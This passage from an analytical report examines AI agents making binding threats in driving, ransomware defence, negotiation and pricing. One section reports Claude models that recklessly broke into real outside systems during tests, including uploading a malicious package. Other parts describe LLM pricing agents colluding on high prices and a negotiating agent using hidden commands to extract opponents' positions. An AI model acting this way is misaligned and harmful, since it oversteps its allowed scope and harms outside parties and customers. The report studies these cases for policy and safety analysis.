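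The experiment had no car that always stopped, so it doesn't measure how much time the threat saved.

### Waymo changes its driving style

Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in San Francisco and several other American cities. The reporter Katherine Bindley explained in NPR's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025) that when two human drivers reach a four-way stop together, the more assertive one usually goes first. Waymo's cars used to always let the other driver go first.

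By late 2025 the cars were behaving differently. *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) quotes Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management, as saying Waymo had been trying to make them "confidently assertive". He said Waymo had to do this to expand in San Francisco because the city gets so busy, and that overly passive cars disrupt traffic. In the delay table, waiting times rise much faster than the number of people in the way, which makes his explanation plausible.

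Some of the time saved came from driving around stopped vehicles, which isn't a game of chicken because a threat wouldn't move them. Jennifer Jeffries, who had spent nearly 3,000 minutes in Waymos, used to avoid taking them downtown. One had kept her waiting for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture. Ludwick said the cars now go around a stopped delivery truck, even if that means crossing a double yellow line. Jeffries now takes Waymos downtown and thinks they drive as well as an Uber driver, though they sometimes pass very close to other cars.

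A Waymo startled Marc Schreiber in a crosswalk by accelerating as soon as he had passed the front of it. Police in San Bruno stopped another in September 2025 after it made an illegal U-turn, but California law at the time didn't let them cite a car without a driver. Another Waymo killed a well-known neighbourhood cat. Ludwick wouldn't comment on specific violations, and the company maintained that it designs its cars to respect the rules of the road. EVMagz's *Waymo robotaxis shift to more assertive driving style confirmed by Alphabet unit* also links to a report that Waymo would file a voluntary software recall over its cars' behaviour near school buses, but this doesn't show that the more assertive style caused the problem.

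Waymo reported that its cars had 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers, and said they had driven 100 million miles without a driver. Neither figure compares the cars' earlier driving style with the more assertive one. Bindley's article gives no measurements of delay either, so the evidence here that assertiveness saved time is the company's explanation and passengers' experience.

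### Taking a turn without forcing one

A car can go first without threatening anybody. Bindley told NPR that a Waymo is now more likely to take its turn when it reaches a four-way stop before another car. It can start promptly and still brake if the other driver pulls out. This works with drivers who respect the order of arrival and with those who are too late to get in front. In Fox and colleagues' model, too, a lead by one side settles who goes first.

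The same car will still lose 5 seconds when a driver who knows it will brake cuts in. To deter that driver, the car would have to credibly threaten not to brake. This would be a binding threat, which the passenger would be desperate to withdraw if the other car kept coming. The threat also fails the working test from the start of the report, because the right to go first doesn't include a right to hit someone who wrongly gets in the way, and a collision is far out of proportion to a 5-second delay.

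Bindley also describes a Waymo at a multilane four-way stop that set off alongside the car next to it to avoid waiting its turn. The Waymo didn't have priority, so it depended on other drivers holding back.

Someone other than the car can impose the penalty, so that the car can brake for everyone. Millard-Ball suggested that cities could put up fences and enforce jaywalking laws more strictly, or give the streets over to pedestrians. A fine that feels as bad as losing 600 seconds would deter someone who saves 5 seconds by stepping out, if the chance of being fined is above one in 120.

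### Language models bargaining over road space

Zhou, Chen and Li (2026), in *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic*, studied a more abstract contest in which one language-model agent represented all the driverless vehicles on a road and another represented all the human-driven ones. For up to five rounds, each agent claimed a share of the road, and they had a deal once their claims added up to no more than the whole. If they never agreed, each side got a share based on its number of vehicles, worth about a third less because of the delay.

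The agents reached agreement in 750 of 1,080 trials. They almost always agreed when both had instructions to be fair, but only about 30% of the time when both had instructions to be aggressive. Both agents used Gemma3-12B, a small model that Google has since replaced.

All 330 failed negotiations contained what the researchers call conflict escalation, compared with only 20 of the 750 successful ones, but most of the successful ones ended before escalation was possible. Escalation means that one agent dismisses or pressures the other, and the other then raises its previous claim. It can't happen in the first round, when neither agent has a previous claim. Every failed negotiation ran for five rounds, or ten turns. Subtracting those turns from the 4,958 in the whole experiment leaves an average of 2.2 for each success, so at least 671 of the 750 agreements came in the first round. At most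 79 could have contained escalation, and 20 did. Zhou and colleagues also caution that escalation had more chances to occur in longer negotiations, and that the pattern doesn't establish what caused the failures.

### How far the comparison goes

A buyer with a firm offer of 60 might reasonably accept losing one deal in three, because the successful deals make up for it. Nobody would accept a collision at one crossing in three to save time at the other two. A failed purchase loses money for the two parties to the deal, whereas a car that threatens not to brake risks injuring a pedestrian for its passenger's convenience. So the objections to such a car don't directly apply to an agent that won't raise its price.

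Encounters on the road also last only seconds, which is too short to inspect the other side's instructions or explain a limit. But a fleet that runs the same software can gain a reputation quickly, as the minibuses did. A popular shopping agent could have the same problem if sellers learned that it always gave in. A company's own agent with private instructions would be harder to predict.

Traffic rules also often determine who should go first. Waymo could save time just by having its cars go when they had the right of way. But when a buyer values a good at 100 and it costs the seller 40, no comparable rule determines who should get the difference of 60.

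## Deterring cyberattack and extortion

Criminals who lock a company's files and demand money are entitled to nothing, so a threat against them is easier to justify than a threat against a seller who wants a better price. A company that leaves its defence to an AI agent still has to decide what the agent will do after an attack. It could commit the agent to refuse to pay any ransom, to cut the attacker off and report the attack, or to strike back at the attacker's systems.

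| Commitment | Would the company still want this after an attack? | Who bears the cost if deterrence fails? |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse a ransom | Often not, if paying is the cheapest way to recover | The company and the people who rely on its services |
| Cut off and report | Usually | The company while its systems are down, and anyone it cuts off by mistake |
| Strike back | Seldom, because the damage is already done | The owners of the machines it hits, and the company if it faces prosecution or another attack |

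Cutting off an intruder limits the damage, so the company would want to do it even if no attacker had heard of the policy. The threat to do so is therefore usually self-enforcing, and an agent that is unable to make any binding threats can still make it. Threats to refuse a ransom or to strike back, however, are often binding.

### Refusing to pay

Suppose criminals spend £10,000 attacking a company and demand £50,000 to unlock its systems, which would cost £80,000 to rebuild. If the criminals keep their word, the company saves £30,000 by paying, and they make £40,000. If something binds the company not to pay and the criminals know it, they would lose £10,000 by attacking, so they have no reason to do it.

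Criminals often can't tell which victims will refuse to pay. In this example, each £50,000 payment covers the cost of five attacks, so criminals who can't tell will keep attacking until more than 80% of victims refuse. In April 2026 a British minister said that 52% of businesses had a rule or policy against paying, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cybercrime and Cybersecurity* (2026). Even if all of those businesses refused, the criminals would still make an average profit of £14,000 per attack.

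A company can easily drop its own rule against paying ransoms when its files are locked. It can refuse to give its agent authority to pay, but the criminals can contact the directors instead, just as the seller in the earlier example could email the buyer. A legal ban is a stronger commitment because it binds the directors too. North Carolina bars public bodies from paying ransoms or communicating with the attackers. Rob Main, the state's chief risk officer, said in The Record's *An inside look into states' efforts to ban gov't ransomware payments* that the law takes the decision "off the table". He added that paying encourages more attacks and doesn't guarantee the safe return of the data.

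The state's House passed the ban unanimously around the time of the Colonial Pipeline attack, which caused fuel shortages and led the company to pay $4.4 million, according to Government Technology. Florida's ban for state and local agencies followed on July 1, 2022, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *Ransomware*. Tennessee also restricts payments by public bodies, but American law generally lets private companies pay, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2024). The main exception is a payment that would breach sanctions.

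There is little evidence on whether these bans reduce attacks. In 2022 StateScoop called them brand-new and untested, and the data needed to judge them remain poor. The British minister said that, because of under-reporting, there was no authoritative estimate of how often victims pay, though industry reports suggested that payment rates were falling. The state bans can't explain much of a general decline, because they cover only public bodies in a few places.

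A ban can also hurt victims before it deters anyone. IBM's *Should there be a total ban on ransomware payments?* reports that the Ransomware Task Force, a group at the Institute for Security and Technology, warned that an American ban introduced now would make the harm worse. The group said most organisations were still underprepared to recover from an attack, and small businesses might not survive a long disruption.

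The people who suffer most from an attack often have no say in whether to pay the ransom. In June 2024 criminals attacked Synnovis, which runs pathology services for the National Health Service in London. The attack delayed more than 11,000 appointments and procedures and contributed to a patient's death, according to a ministerial statement in UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience* (2025). These were effects of the attack itself, but refusing to pay would hurt the same people if it prolonged such an outage.

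### The British ban

The UK is preparing a broader ban. In January 2025 the Home Office began consulting on a ban on payments by the public sector and critical infrastructure, a "payment prevention regime" for other victims, and compulsory reporting of attacks. The Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026), published on December 3, confirms that the ban will cover schools, councils, hospitals and infrastructure such as power stations and transport hubs. The ban is not yet law, but the government plans to include it in the National Security Bill.

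The payment prevention regime would have required other victims to tell officials before paying, so that the government could block payments that breached sanctions. Martin (2026), in *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements*, reports that the new plan drops this requirement. Medium and large organisations will have to report an attack within 72 hours, but they can wait until after paying a ransom to disclose it.

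The ban will deter criminals only if they know whom it covers. They can easily recognise a school or a hospital, but for security reasons the government won't publish a full list of critical infrastructure. Martin reports that the government gave no answer to the question of why criminals would hold back if they can't tell whether a victim may pay. Experts also doubt that a targeted ban will change whom criminals attack, because most attacks are opportunistic.

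Security Minister Dan Jarvis has said the UK's ban on ransomware payments will have national security exemptions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Ransomware Payment Ban to Come with Exemptions, Security Minster Say*. An exemption could prevent a disaster if paying a ransom were the only way to restore a vital service. But it would also give criminals a reason to make their attacks more dangerous, because only a serious enough attack could still earn a ransom.

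### Kavka's paradoxes of deterrence

Retaliating against a ransomware attacker doesn't unlock the victim's files. Philosophers studied this problem during the Cold War, when the retaliation was nuclear. Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, imagined a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by really intending to retaliate, because its rival would probably discover a bluff. If the attack came anyway, retaliation would kill millions of innocent people and might end the human race.

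Kavka defined a "special deterrent situation" by four conditions. The defender probably has to intend to harm innocent people in order to prevent an extremely harmful and unjust act. The intention would very likely work. The threatened harm is very large, but not much larger than the harm it would prevent. And if deterrence failed, the defender would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate. Kavka also assumed that when so much harm is at stake, people should do whatever has the best expected consequences, provided that it carries only a small risk of their doing something inherently evil. Three paradoxes follow:

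1. It can be right to intend something that it would be wrong to do. Most people think that intending a wrong is itself wrong, since an intention normally matters because of the act it leads to. But a deterrent intention also affects what other people do, and if it succeeds, the defender never carries it out.
2. A rational and morally good person can't form this intention, for much the same reason that nobody can easily intend to drink Kavka's toxin. A vengeful person can. Being good therefore prevents somebody from doing the right thing.
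3. It can be right for good people to try to corrupt themselves, for instance through a programme of re-education that would leave them willing to retaliate.

Kavka observed that a defender can avoid corrupting themselves by leaving retaliation to someone known to be vengeful, or to a machine programmed to retaliate automatically. An AI agent could be such a machine, so its owner wouldn't need to become vengeful. The owner would still have to decide whether it is right to build something that may later do wrong.

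Few cyberattacks come close to meeting Kavka's conditions, and he thought real cases of any kind would be rare because bluffing usually works well enough. His moral argument for threatening innocent people depends on preventing a catastrophe, so it can't justify threatening them to protect a company's sales records. But the problem about rationality applies to much smaller threats, because a company that cares only about money still has no obvious reason to spend £20,000 on retaliation that recovers nothing.

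### Can it be rational to carry out the threat?

In 1984 David Gauthier, who also defended drinking the toxin, argued that retaliation can be rational even then. As MacIntosh (1991) reconstructs the argument in *Retaliation Rationalized*, intending to retaliate is rational because it offers the best prospects, and since nobody can rationally intend an irrational act, retaliating must be rational too. On this view, a rational person chooses the best policy and then follows it, without asking at each step whether following it is still in their interest.

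The philosopher David Lewis argued in *Devil's bargains and the real world* (1984) that forming an intention and carrying it out are separate acts, so one can be right and the other wrong. On this view, a company might be right to install an agent that retaliates, because doing so will probably prevent attacks, even though any retaliation would be wrong. Lewis accepted that the right act might cause the wrong one, and called this sad but not contradictory.

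Another philosopher, Mark Vorobej, used Gauthier's own standard to argue against him. A policy of retaliation is best before an attack because it may deter the attacker, but after an attack the best policy is not to retaliate, so a person who follows the best policy will drop the old one. Gauthier's answer was that the original choice already allowed for the risk of failure, so considering it again counts it twice. MacIntosh rejects that answer because the original choice weighed a chance of deterrence against a risk of pointless harm, and after an attack only the harm is left.

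MacIntosh's own solution is for people to change their preferences. If wanting to retaliate would prevent an attack, it is rational to come to want to, and retaliating then serves the person's new preferences. He also considers treating a disposition to retaliate as an irrevocable mechanism, like a deadman switch, which can make sense to build even if what it later does makes no sense in itself. This mechanism is the closest to an automatic agent, but the argument justifies only the decision to install one.

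Gauthier later changed his mind. *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) describes two farmers who share a lane, one of whom threatens to stop maintaining it if the other stops helping. If the other stops anyway, the first farmer would be worse off carrying out the threat than if he had never made it. Gauthier concluded that carrying out a single failed threat of this kind is normally irrational, and that a rational person therefore can't sincerely make such a threat.

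Gauthier allowed an exception for threats made as part of a policy. Suppose a company suffers ten attacks a year at £30,000 each. It adopts a policy of hiring investigators and helping the police build a case after every attack, at £20,000 each time, and attacks fall to four a year. Its yearly cost, including the investigations, falls from £300,000 to £200,000. On Gauthier's revised view, the company can rationally pay for each investigation, even if it recovers nothing, because it is still better off than it would have been without the policy.

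This reasoning doesn't apply to what Gauthier called apocalyptic threats. If a single response would bankrupt the company, carrying it out would cost more than the policy had ever saved. A rational company therefore couldn't sincerely adopt a policy that required such a response, however unlikely it was to be needed.

### Reputation without a paradox

A simpler reason to respond is that other attackers may be watching. In the example, an investigation costs two thirds as much as an attack, so investigating pays for itself if every three investigations prevent at least two later attacks. The threat is then self-enforcing, so the agent doesn't have to bind itself. Lewis likewise noted that staking one's reputation on a threat can give one a good reason to carry it out, which removes the paradox.

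This works only if attackers learn about the response and the company expects more attacks. A business that expects one attack in twenty years gains little from a reputation for toughness. Reputation also works less well when many companies use the same security agent, because attackers learn how the product responds rather than how each customer does. If 1,000 companies use the agent and one pays £20,000 for an investigation, nearly all the benefit goes to the other 999, so that company would rather not pay. The supplier could solve this by charging every customer a small fee and paying for the investigations itself.

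### The law on striking back

An American company that breaks into its attacker's computers can face prosecution under the same law as the attacker. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation to obtain information or cause damage. It exempts authorised work by law enforcement and intelligence agencies, but not retaliation by private victims. A threat to strike back this way therefore fails the working test's requirement that the principal be entitled to do what it threatens.

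Some members of Congress have tried to change this. The Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, introduced in 2017 and again in 2019 but never passed, would have given some victims a defence against prosecution if they notified the FBI before entering an attacker's network. Even so, the bill called for a high degree of confidence about who was responsible, and it would have let Americans hit by such a response sue for damages.

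### Hitting the wrong party

Suppose a security service handles 1,000 incidents and blames the wrong party in 5% of them. If its agent retaliates automatically every time, 50 responses hit an innocent party. If people review each case first and catch four out of five mistakes, the number falls to 10. Retaliation doesn't stop the attack in progress, so it can usually wait for that review.

Cutting off an intruder is more urgent than striking back, and the company can more easily undo a mistake. A strike that destroys somebody's data may do permanent damage, whereas 50 innocent users blocked for three hours each lose 150 hours of access in total. Losing access could still be serious for a hospital that needs a supplier's system, so the agent should alert a person immediately and make the block easy to lift.

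The error rate may also rise once attackers know about the policy. They often work through hijacked computers, and an attacker could use a rival's machines so that the agent strikes the rival. Also, if a shared database wrongly lists a hospital's server as hostile, every copy of the agent might attack it at once.

Retaliating against a hijacked computer would harm its owner, who is already one of the attacker's victims. Lewis objected to nuclear retaliation on similar grounds, saying it would mostly harm people whom the Soviet government itself ruled by fear. He also argued that a commander could be right to retaliate after a nuclear attack, because nobody could know that it would be useless, and it might disarm the enemy or stop the war. That argument depends on somebody weighing the evidence at the time, which an automatic response doesn't allow.

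A defender can also retaliate when no attack has occurred. Schelling (1960), in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, mentions warnings that seagulls or meteors might look like aircraft or missiles on a radar screen. A security agent could make the same mistake when a software fault or an authorised test looks like an attack.

### Intruders that a threat would not have stopped

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found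 no attempt at concealment.

Other companies had similar accidents. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) reports one, and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026) describes others.

A threat of retaliation would probably not have stopped the Claude models. They had already discounted other signs that the systems were real, and could have taken a warning as part of the exercise. Automatic retaliation by a victim would have hit a company that hadn't meant to attack anyone, or the owner of an intermediate machine. Blocking the intruder doesn't depend on what the intruder believes, and a report to the laboratory could have led its staff to stop the test.

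The laboratories themselves can be deterred, because if they expect to pay for the damage, they have more reason to check that a test is isolated before it starts. A victim can seek that payment through the courts, without having an agent strike back.

### Redirecting a threat towards something harmless

A *surrogate goal* is an extra goal that a principal gives an agent so that other people can threaten it instead of something the principal cares about. It is meant to make extortion less harmful when deterrence fails. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who wants Bob to leave a local market and threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business. Bob tells his agent to care as much about stopping Alice from burning $100 of her own money as about stopping the advertisements.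 Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success and at the same cost to herself.

Suppose leaving the market would cost Bob $200, the advertisements would cost him $500, and his agent gives in to each kind of threat 30% of the time. If Alice always carries out a threat that fails, the advertising threat costs Bob $410 on average. The threat to burn money costs him only $60, because he loses nothing when his agent refuses.

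Alice has to believe the agent will treat the two threats alike. She also has no reason of her own to prefer the harmless one. Bob could make his agent slightly less likely to give in to the advertising threat, but that could hurt him if Alice didn't know about the surrogate goal and threatened the advertisements.

Bob also has to be unable to change his mind. Once Alice threatens to burn her money, he would like his agent to ignore her, and if she expects that, she will go back to threatening the advertisements. A surrogate goal therefore needs a commitment device, even though it involves no retaliation. An agent that can't bind itself at all couldn't commit to giving in, so Bob would have to arrange the commitment some other way.

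The idea is harder to apply to ransomware. Once criminals have locked the files, it costs them almost nothing to leave them locked, so the equivalent harmless threat would be to burn almost nothing. If an agent paid thousands of pounds to prevent that, anybody could demand money from it. The agent would have to respond only to people who could show they were able to do the real damage.

### The 2026 test of surrogate goals

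Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could follow such a goal in 101 scenarios. In one, a fraudulent company wants a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. It threatens either to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant or to burn the same amount of its own money. Each scenario also had a pointless threat, such as spending money on pineapple pizzas, which the agent should ignore. The models could only give in or refuse. The researchers sampled 20 answers to each threat to estimate how often the models gave in.

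The researchers compared four methods:

1. A prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
2. Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, taught the model to respond to the harmless threat as it would to the ordinary one.
3. A three-step procedure asked the model to detect a harmless threat, translate it into the ordinary threat it stood for, and respond to the translation. Each step took place in a separate conversation, so the model didn't see the harmless version when it chose its response.
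4. A variant of the three-step procedure used a model fine-tuned for the translation.

Fine-tuning made the responses to the two kinds of threat most alike. The three-step procedure did almost as well, and the simple prompt did much worse. But GPT-3.5 often refused to translate the threats, so the three-step procedure gave valid results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

A surrogate goal could also make an agent waste effort protecting money when nobody is threatening its user. Oesterheld and colleagues tested for this with 1,216 other scenarios in which the agent could stop money from burning. The three-step procedure changed the models' choices by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for fine-tuning. The simple prompt changed them by a little over 5 points when the models could reason in writing first, and by more than 10 when they couldn't. The simple prompt also made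 Claude 3 Opus do much worse on general ability tests, apparently because the model refused more questions, but GPT-4's scores stayed about the same. The researchers favoured the three-step procedure because it had the fewest side effects.

The paper appeared in April 2026, but the researchers had fine-tuned GPT-3.5 in April 2024. Several generations of models have since replaced the ones the paper used, which were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Newer models may follow a simple prompt better.

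They may also be less willing to give in to any threat. Some models in the study initially refused nearly every time, so the researchers had to change the instructions to get a mix of responses. An agent that always refuses already treats both threats alike, but gives Alice no reason to choose the harmless one.

The experiment did not include an Alice who chose between the threats, so it did not test whether a real extortionist would accept the substitute. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest measuring how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat. They also note that translation gets harder when the target has more options. For example, if Bob could run favourable advertisements in response to hostile ones, it isn't clear what his agent should do when Alice threatens only to burn her money.

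## What users would lose if agents could not bind themselves

A surrogate goal needs a commitment device, but most threats people want from an agent do not. A designer could remove an agent's ability to state a threat, be bound by it, or carry it out, and surrogate goals and the various kinds of threats rely on these abilities differently.

| Threat | Self-enforcing? | What the agent must be able to do | Who else could supply the commitment | Who loses if the threat fails |
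|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave for a better offer | Yes | State it and carry it out | Nobody needs to | Both sides, if the walk-away price is wrong |
| Refuse to go past a price limit | No | State it and be bound by it | A marketplace, or a principal nobody can reach | Both sides, who miss a good deal |
| Collect a deposit after a breach | Usually | State it | A court or a deposit holder | Whoever paid the deposit, sometimes because of false evidence |
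| Sue over a debt | Yes, if the claim is worth more than suing costs | State it | A lawyer on a contingency fee, or an insurer | Both sides, through legal costs |
| Drive on at a crossing | No | Be bound by it and carry it out | A city that fines people for stepping out | The pedestrian and the passengers |
| Refuse a ransom | Often not | Be bound by it | A legal ban | The company and the people who rely on it |
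| Cut off an intruder | Usually | State it and carry it out | Nobody needs to | Users blocked by mistake |
| Strike back at an attacker | Seldom | Be bound by it and carry it out | Police and courts, with lawful penalties | Owners of hijacked computers |

If agents could not bind themselves, only the four threats that require a bound agent would be affected. Two of these, driving into a pedestrian and breaking into an attacker's computer, fail the working test anyway. The third is a company's refusal to pay a ransom, and a legal ban binds the directors to refuse more firmly than their own software can. The fourth is a buyer's price limit, which few buyers have a marketplace or an absent board to hold them to. What users would lose therefore depends mostly on how much a binding price limit helps them in ordinary bargaining.

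### When both sides can bind

For example, a good might be worth 40 to the seller and 100 to the buyer, with no rival offers. If neither side binds itself, they split the gain at a price of 70. A buyer that binds itself pays at most 45, and a seller that binds itself takes at least 95.

| | Seller not bound | Seller bound |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer not bound | Buyer 30, seller 30 | Buyer 5, seller 55 |
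| Buyer bound | Buyer 55, seller 5 | Buyer 0, seller 0 |

This is the game of chicken again. Binding itself gains the buyer 25 if the seller hasn't bound itself and loses the buyer 5 if the seller has.

Suppose each side has to choose without seeing the other's choice, and each binds with probability p. A buyer who binds gets 55 when the seller hasn't bound itself and nothing otherwise. A buyer who doesn't bind gets 5 from a bound seller and 30 from an unbound one. In a symmetric equilibrium the two choices must be worth the same, since otherwise the buyer would always pick the better one:

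55(1 − p) = 5p + 30(1 − p)

This gives p = 5/6. Each side gains 55 × 1/6 on average, or about 9.2. Both sides bind in 25 of every 36 negotiations, so 69% of the deals fail even though every deal was worth making.

The game also has equilibria in which one side always binds itself and the other never does, so no deals fail. Shops with fixed prices work roughly like this. But two agents that have never met have no obvious way to decide which of them should bind itself.

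The figure of 9.2 also depends on each side correctly predicting how often the other binds. DiGiovanni deliberately does not assume this in his model of AI bargaining, and without this assumption the result can be worse. If each side thinks the other binds only half the time, it expects 27.5 from binding and 17.5 from not binding, so both bind and every deal fails.

Smaller demands raise the average gain considerably. If a bound side claims 30 + x and leaves the other 30 − x, the same calculation gives p = x/30 and an average gain of 30 − x²/30.

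| Bound buyer pays at most | Bound seller takes at least | How often each side binds | Deals that fail | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 95 | 83% | 69% | 9.2 |
| 57.5 | 82.5 | 42% | 17% | 24.8 |
| 64 | 76 | 20% | 4% | 28.8 |

People who can bind themselves seem to choose modest demands. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) had 288 students divide €12 with a new partner in each of 16 rounds. One player proposed a division and the other accepted or rejected it. In some sessions, the responder could first commit irrevocably to a minimum share, and in others both players could do so simultaneously. When only the responder could commit, theory predicted a demand of €10, but the average was about €6.40. When both could commit, demands clustered around the even split. In the late rounds, almost no deals failed in either version, while a significant number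 still failed among players who couldn't commit.

The 69% figure is not a forecast. The students all knew they were dividing €12, which made an even split easy to find. A buyer's agent usually doesn't know the seller's cost, and an agent built only to maximise its user's gain may not care about fairness.

### One agent without the ability, or all of them

If the buyer's agent can't bind itself and the seller's agent knows this, the seller binds every time. Every deal then goes through, so the two sides together are much better off, but the buyer's gain falls from an average of 9.2 to 5, while the seller's rises from 9.2 to 55. If neither agent can bind itself, each side gains 30, more than three times what they average when both can.

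The buyer loses only because the seller reacts to the buyer's agent being unable to bind itself. A seller who didn't know this would still bind five times in six, and the buyer would average 5 × 5/6 + 30 × 1/6, or 9.2, the same as before. But if the agent were widely used, sellers would probably find out before long, just as pedestrians learned that the driverless minibuses stopped for everyone.

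In a market where only some agents have the incapacity and nobody can tell which, the averages are:

| Agents on each side that can't bind | Deals that fail | Average gain for their users | Average gain for other users |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | – | 9.2 |
| One quarter | 56% | 11.3 | 13.8 |
| One half | 25% | 17.5 | 27.5 |
| Three quarters | 6% | 23.8 | 41.3 |
| All | None | 30 | – |

Everybody gains as fewer agents can bind themselves, but users whose agents still can gain more. In a market where no other agent could bind itself, the first one that could would get its user 55 instead of 30. A company that sells agents as tough negotiators would therefore have a reason to offer such an agent. Keeping all agents unable to bind themselves requires somebody to enforce the limit on both sides, such as a marketplace that rejects bound offers. A single developer can't do this unless its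 agents represent nearly everyone.

### The case for removing the ability

Agents can lock in incompatible demands faster than anyone can stop them. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between AI systems, gives the example of two AIs that can each commit a successor to demanding 60% of a resource. If commitments take time to verify, both may lock in 60% before either learns what the other has done. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, warned that agents who care only about consequences want to commit as early as possible, and that committing too soon can be disastrous. In the buyer and seller example, if commitments are visible at once, whoever binds first gets 55 and the other side gives way, so an agent that stops to find out more about the seller may bind too late.

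A software error can also affect many negotiations at once, whereas human negotiators seldom all make the same mistake at the same time. Suppose a popular agent handles 10,000 purchases a day, and a faulty update makes it read prices in the wrong currency for an hour. That affects about 400 negotiations. Agents that aren't bound can reopen them after the repair, but if the agents are bound, each deal worth 60 stays blocked until the commitment expires, and by then the seller may have sold to somebody else.

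Good threats are also hard to tell from bad ones. An agent usually has only its user's account, and an invented debt can sound as convincing as a real one. Suppose users ask for 100,000 binding threats, 1% of them abusive, and a filter classifies 95% of each kind correctly. It lets through 50 abusive threats that nobody can call off and blocks 4,950 legitimate ones. Attackers could also target the agent itself. The winning negotiator that used hidden commands to extract opponents' positions could have used them to make an opponent bind itself to a terrible price, but only if the opponent had the ability to bind itself.

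### Customers outside the bargain

Two sellers can also threaten each other in ways that hurt their customers. If each expects the other to answer a price cut with its own, both may keep their prices high.

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) showed that simple programs can arrive at high prices by trial and error. In the basic experiment, two simulated sellers set prices simultaneously in repeated rounds. Each program could see the previous round's prices and came to favour choices that had earned more profit. The programs couldn't communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate. After hundreds of thousands of rounds, they typically charged well above the competitive price and somewhat below what a monopolist would charge. The researchers then forced one program to cut its price. The other cut its own price in response, and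 both gradually returned to the old level. Calvano and colleagues interpreted this response as punishment, and it looks much like a binding threat, although nobody programmed the sellers to make one.

Language models reach high prices much faster. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), agents given plain instructions to maximise long-term profit quickly did so in runs of 300 rounds. Prices were higher when the prompt repeated the goal of long-term profit than when it mentioned that a lower price would sell more. To find out why, the researchers took written reasoning about avoiding price wars from some runs and inserted it into others. Prices rose substantially, so reasoning about retaliation was part of the cause. The main results also held for GPT-5.2, a much later model than those in the first experiments.

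One seller that can commit may be enough to harm customers. *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (Brown and MacKay, 2025) models a firm whose program reacts quickly to a slower rival that considers only its current profit. The program undercuts the rival if the rival's price is too low and leaves it alone if the price is high. Customers can end up worse off than if the two firms had openly colluded. In the main version of the model, undercutting a low-priced rival is the faster firm's most profitable response at that moment, so it doesn't need to bind itself to carry out the threat. It does need to bind itself to leave a high-priced rival alone, because undercutting that rival too would make more money in the short run.

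Neither seller in these examples has a reason to complain, so their customers need someone else to protect them. This is the best argument for taking the decision away from users altogether.

### High prices without threats

Making all agents unable to bind themselves might not protect those customers, because threats may not be keeping the prices up. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated Calvano and colleagues' experiment with 1,024 pairs of programs and then froze what each had learned. As in the original, a one-round price cut was usually unprofitable, in this case for 92% of pairs. But when one program was forced to raise its price, the other usually responded with the same kind of price cut, which suggests that these cuts weren't punishment for cheating. A program could also have raised its profit by 17.5% on average with the best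 possible plan of price changes against its partner. Prices stayed high because neither program had tried such a plan.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also matched programs from different pairs. The markup above the competitive price fell by 80%, so each program had adapted to its own partner rather than learned a general policy of retaliation.

Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, does find that algorithms punish price cuts. His algorithms could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 rounds, and in 36% of simulations the punishments made a one-round price cut unprofitable. This is only moderate evidence that the threats keep prices high, because most of Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's pairs passed the same test while still leaving a better plan untried.

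A theoretical result is more damaging to the case for a ban. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proves that preventing threats need not prevent high prices. In its model, one seller deploys a standard learning algorithm, and a second seller then chooses a pricing policy with that algorithm in mind. The second seller can profit from a fixed mix of prices that never responds to what the first one does.

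Suppose two sellers offer a good that costs nothing to make, and customers buy from the cheaper seller at any price up to 100. The second seller charges 100 on 40% of days, chosen at random, and 39 on the rest. The first seller's program can charge 38 and sell every day, or charge 99 and sell on 40% of days for an average of 39.6 a day. It learns to charge 99. Customers pay 63 on average, although competition should have pushed the price close to zero. Neither seller has threatened anybody, and making all agents unable to bind themselves would not change either program.

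The way a company sets up its agent may matter more. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) compared agents in a market where the cheapest seller gets every customer. Agents that saw the full history of both sellers' prices and set a new price each round could keep prices high when they faced copies of themselves. Agents that saw summaries and chose a mix of prices for 25 rounds at a time moved towards the competitive price. The second group fixed its behaviour for longer but charged less, so commitment alone doesn't predict high prices. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) adds that an agent with worse market data than its rival can't reliably detect price cuts, so it can't credibly threaten to punish them. Competition authorities could therefore look at the data pricing agents receive as well as the commitments they can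 make.

### What a ban would cost, and what it would miss

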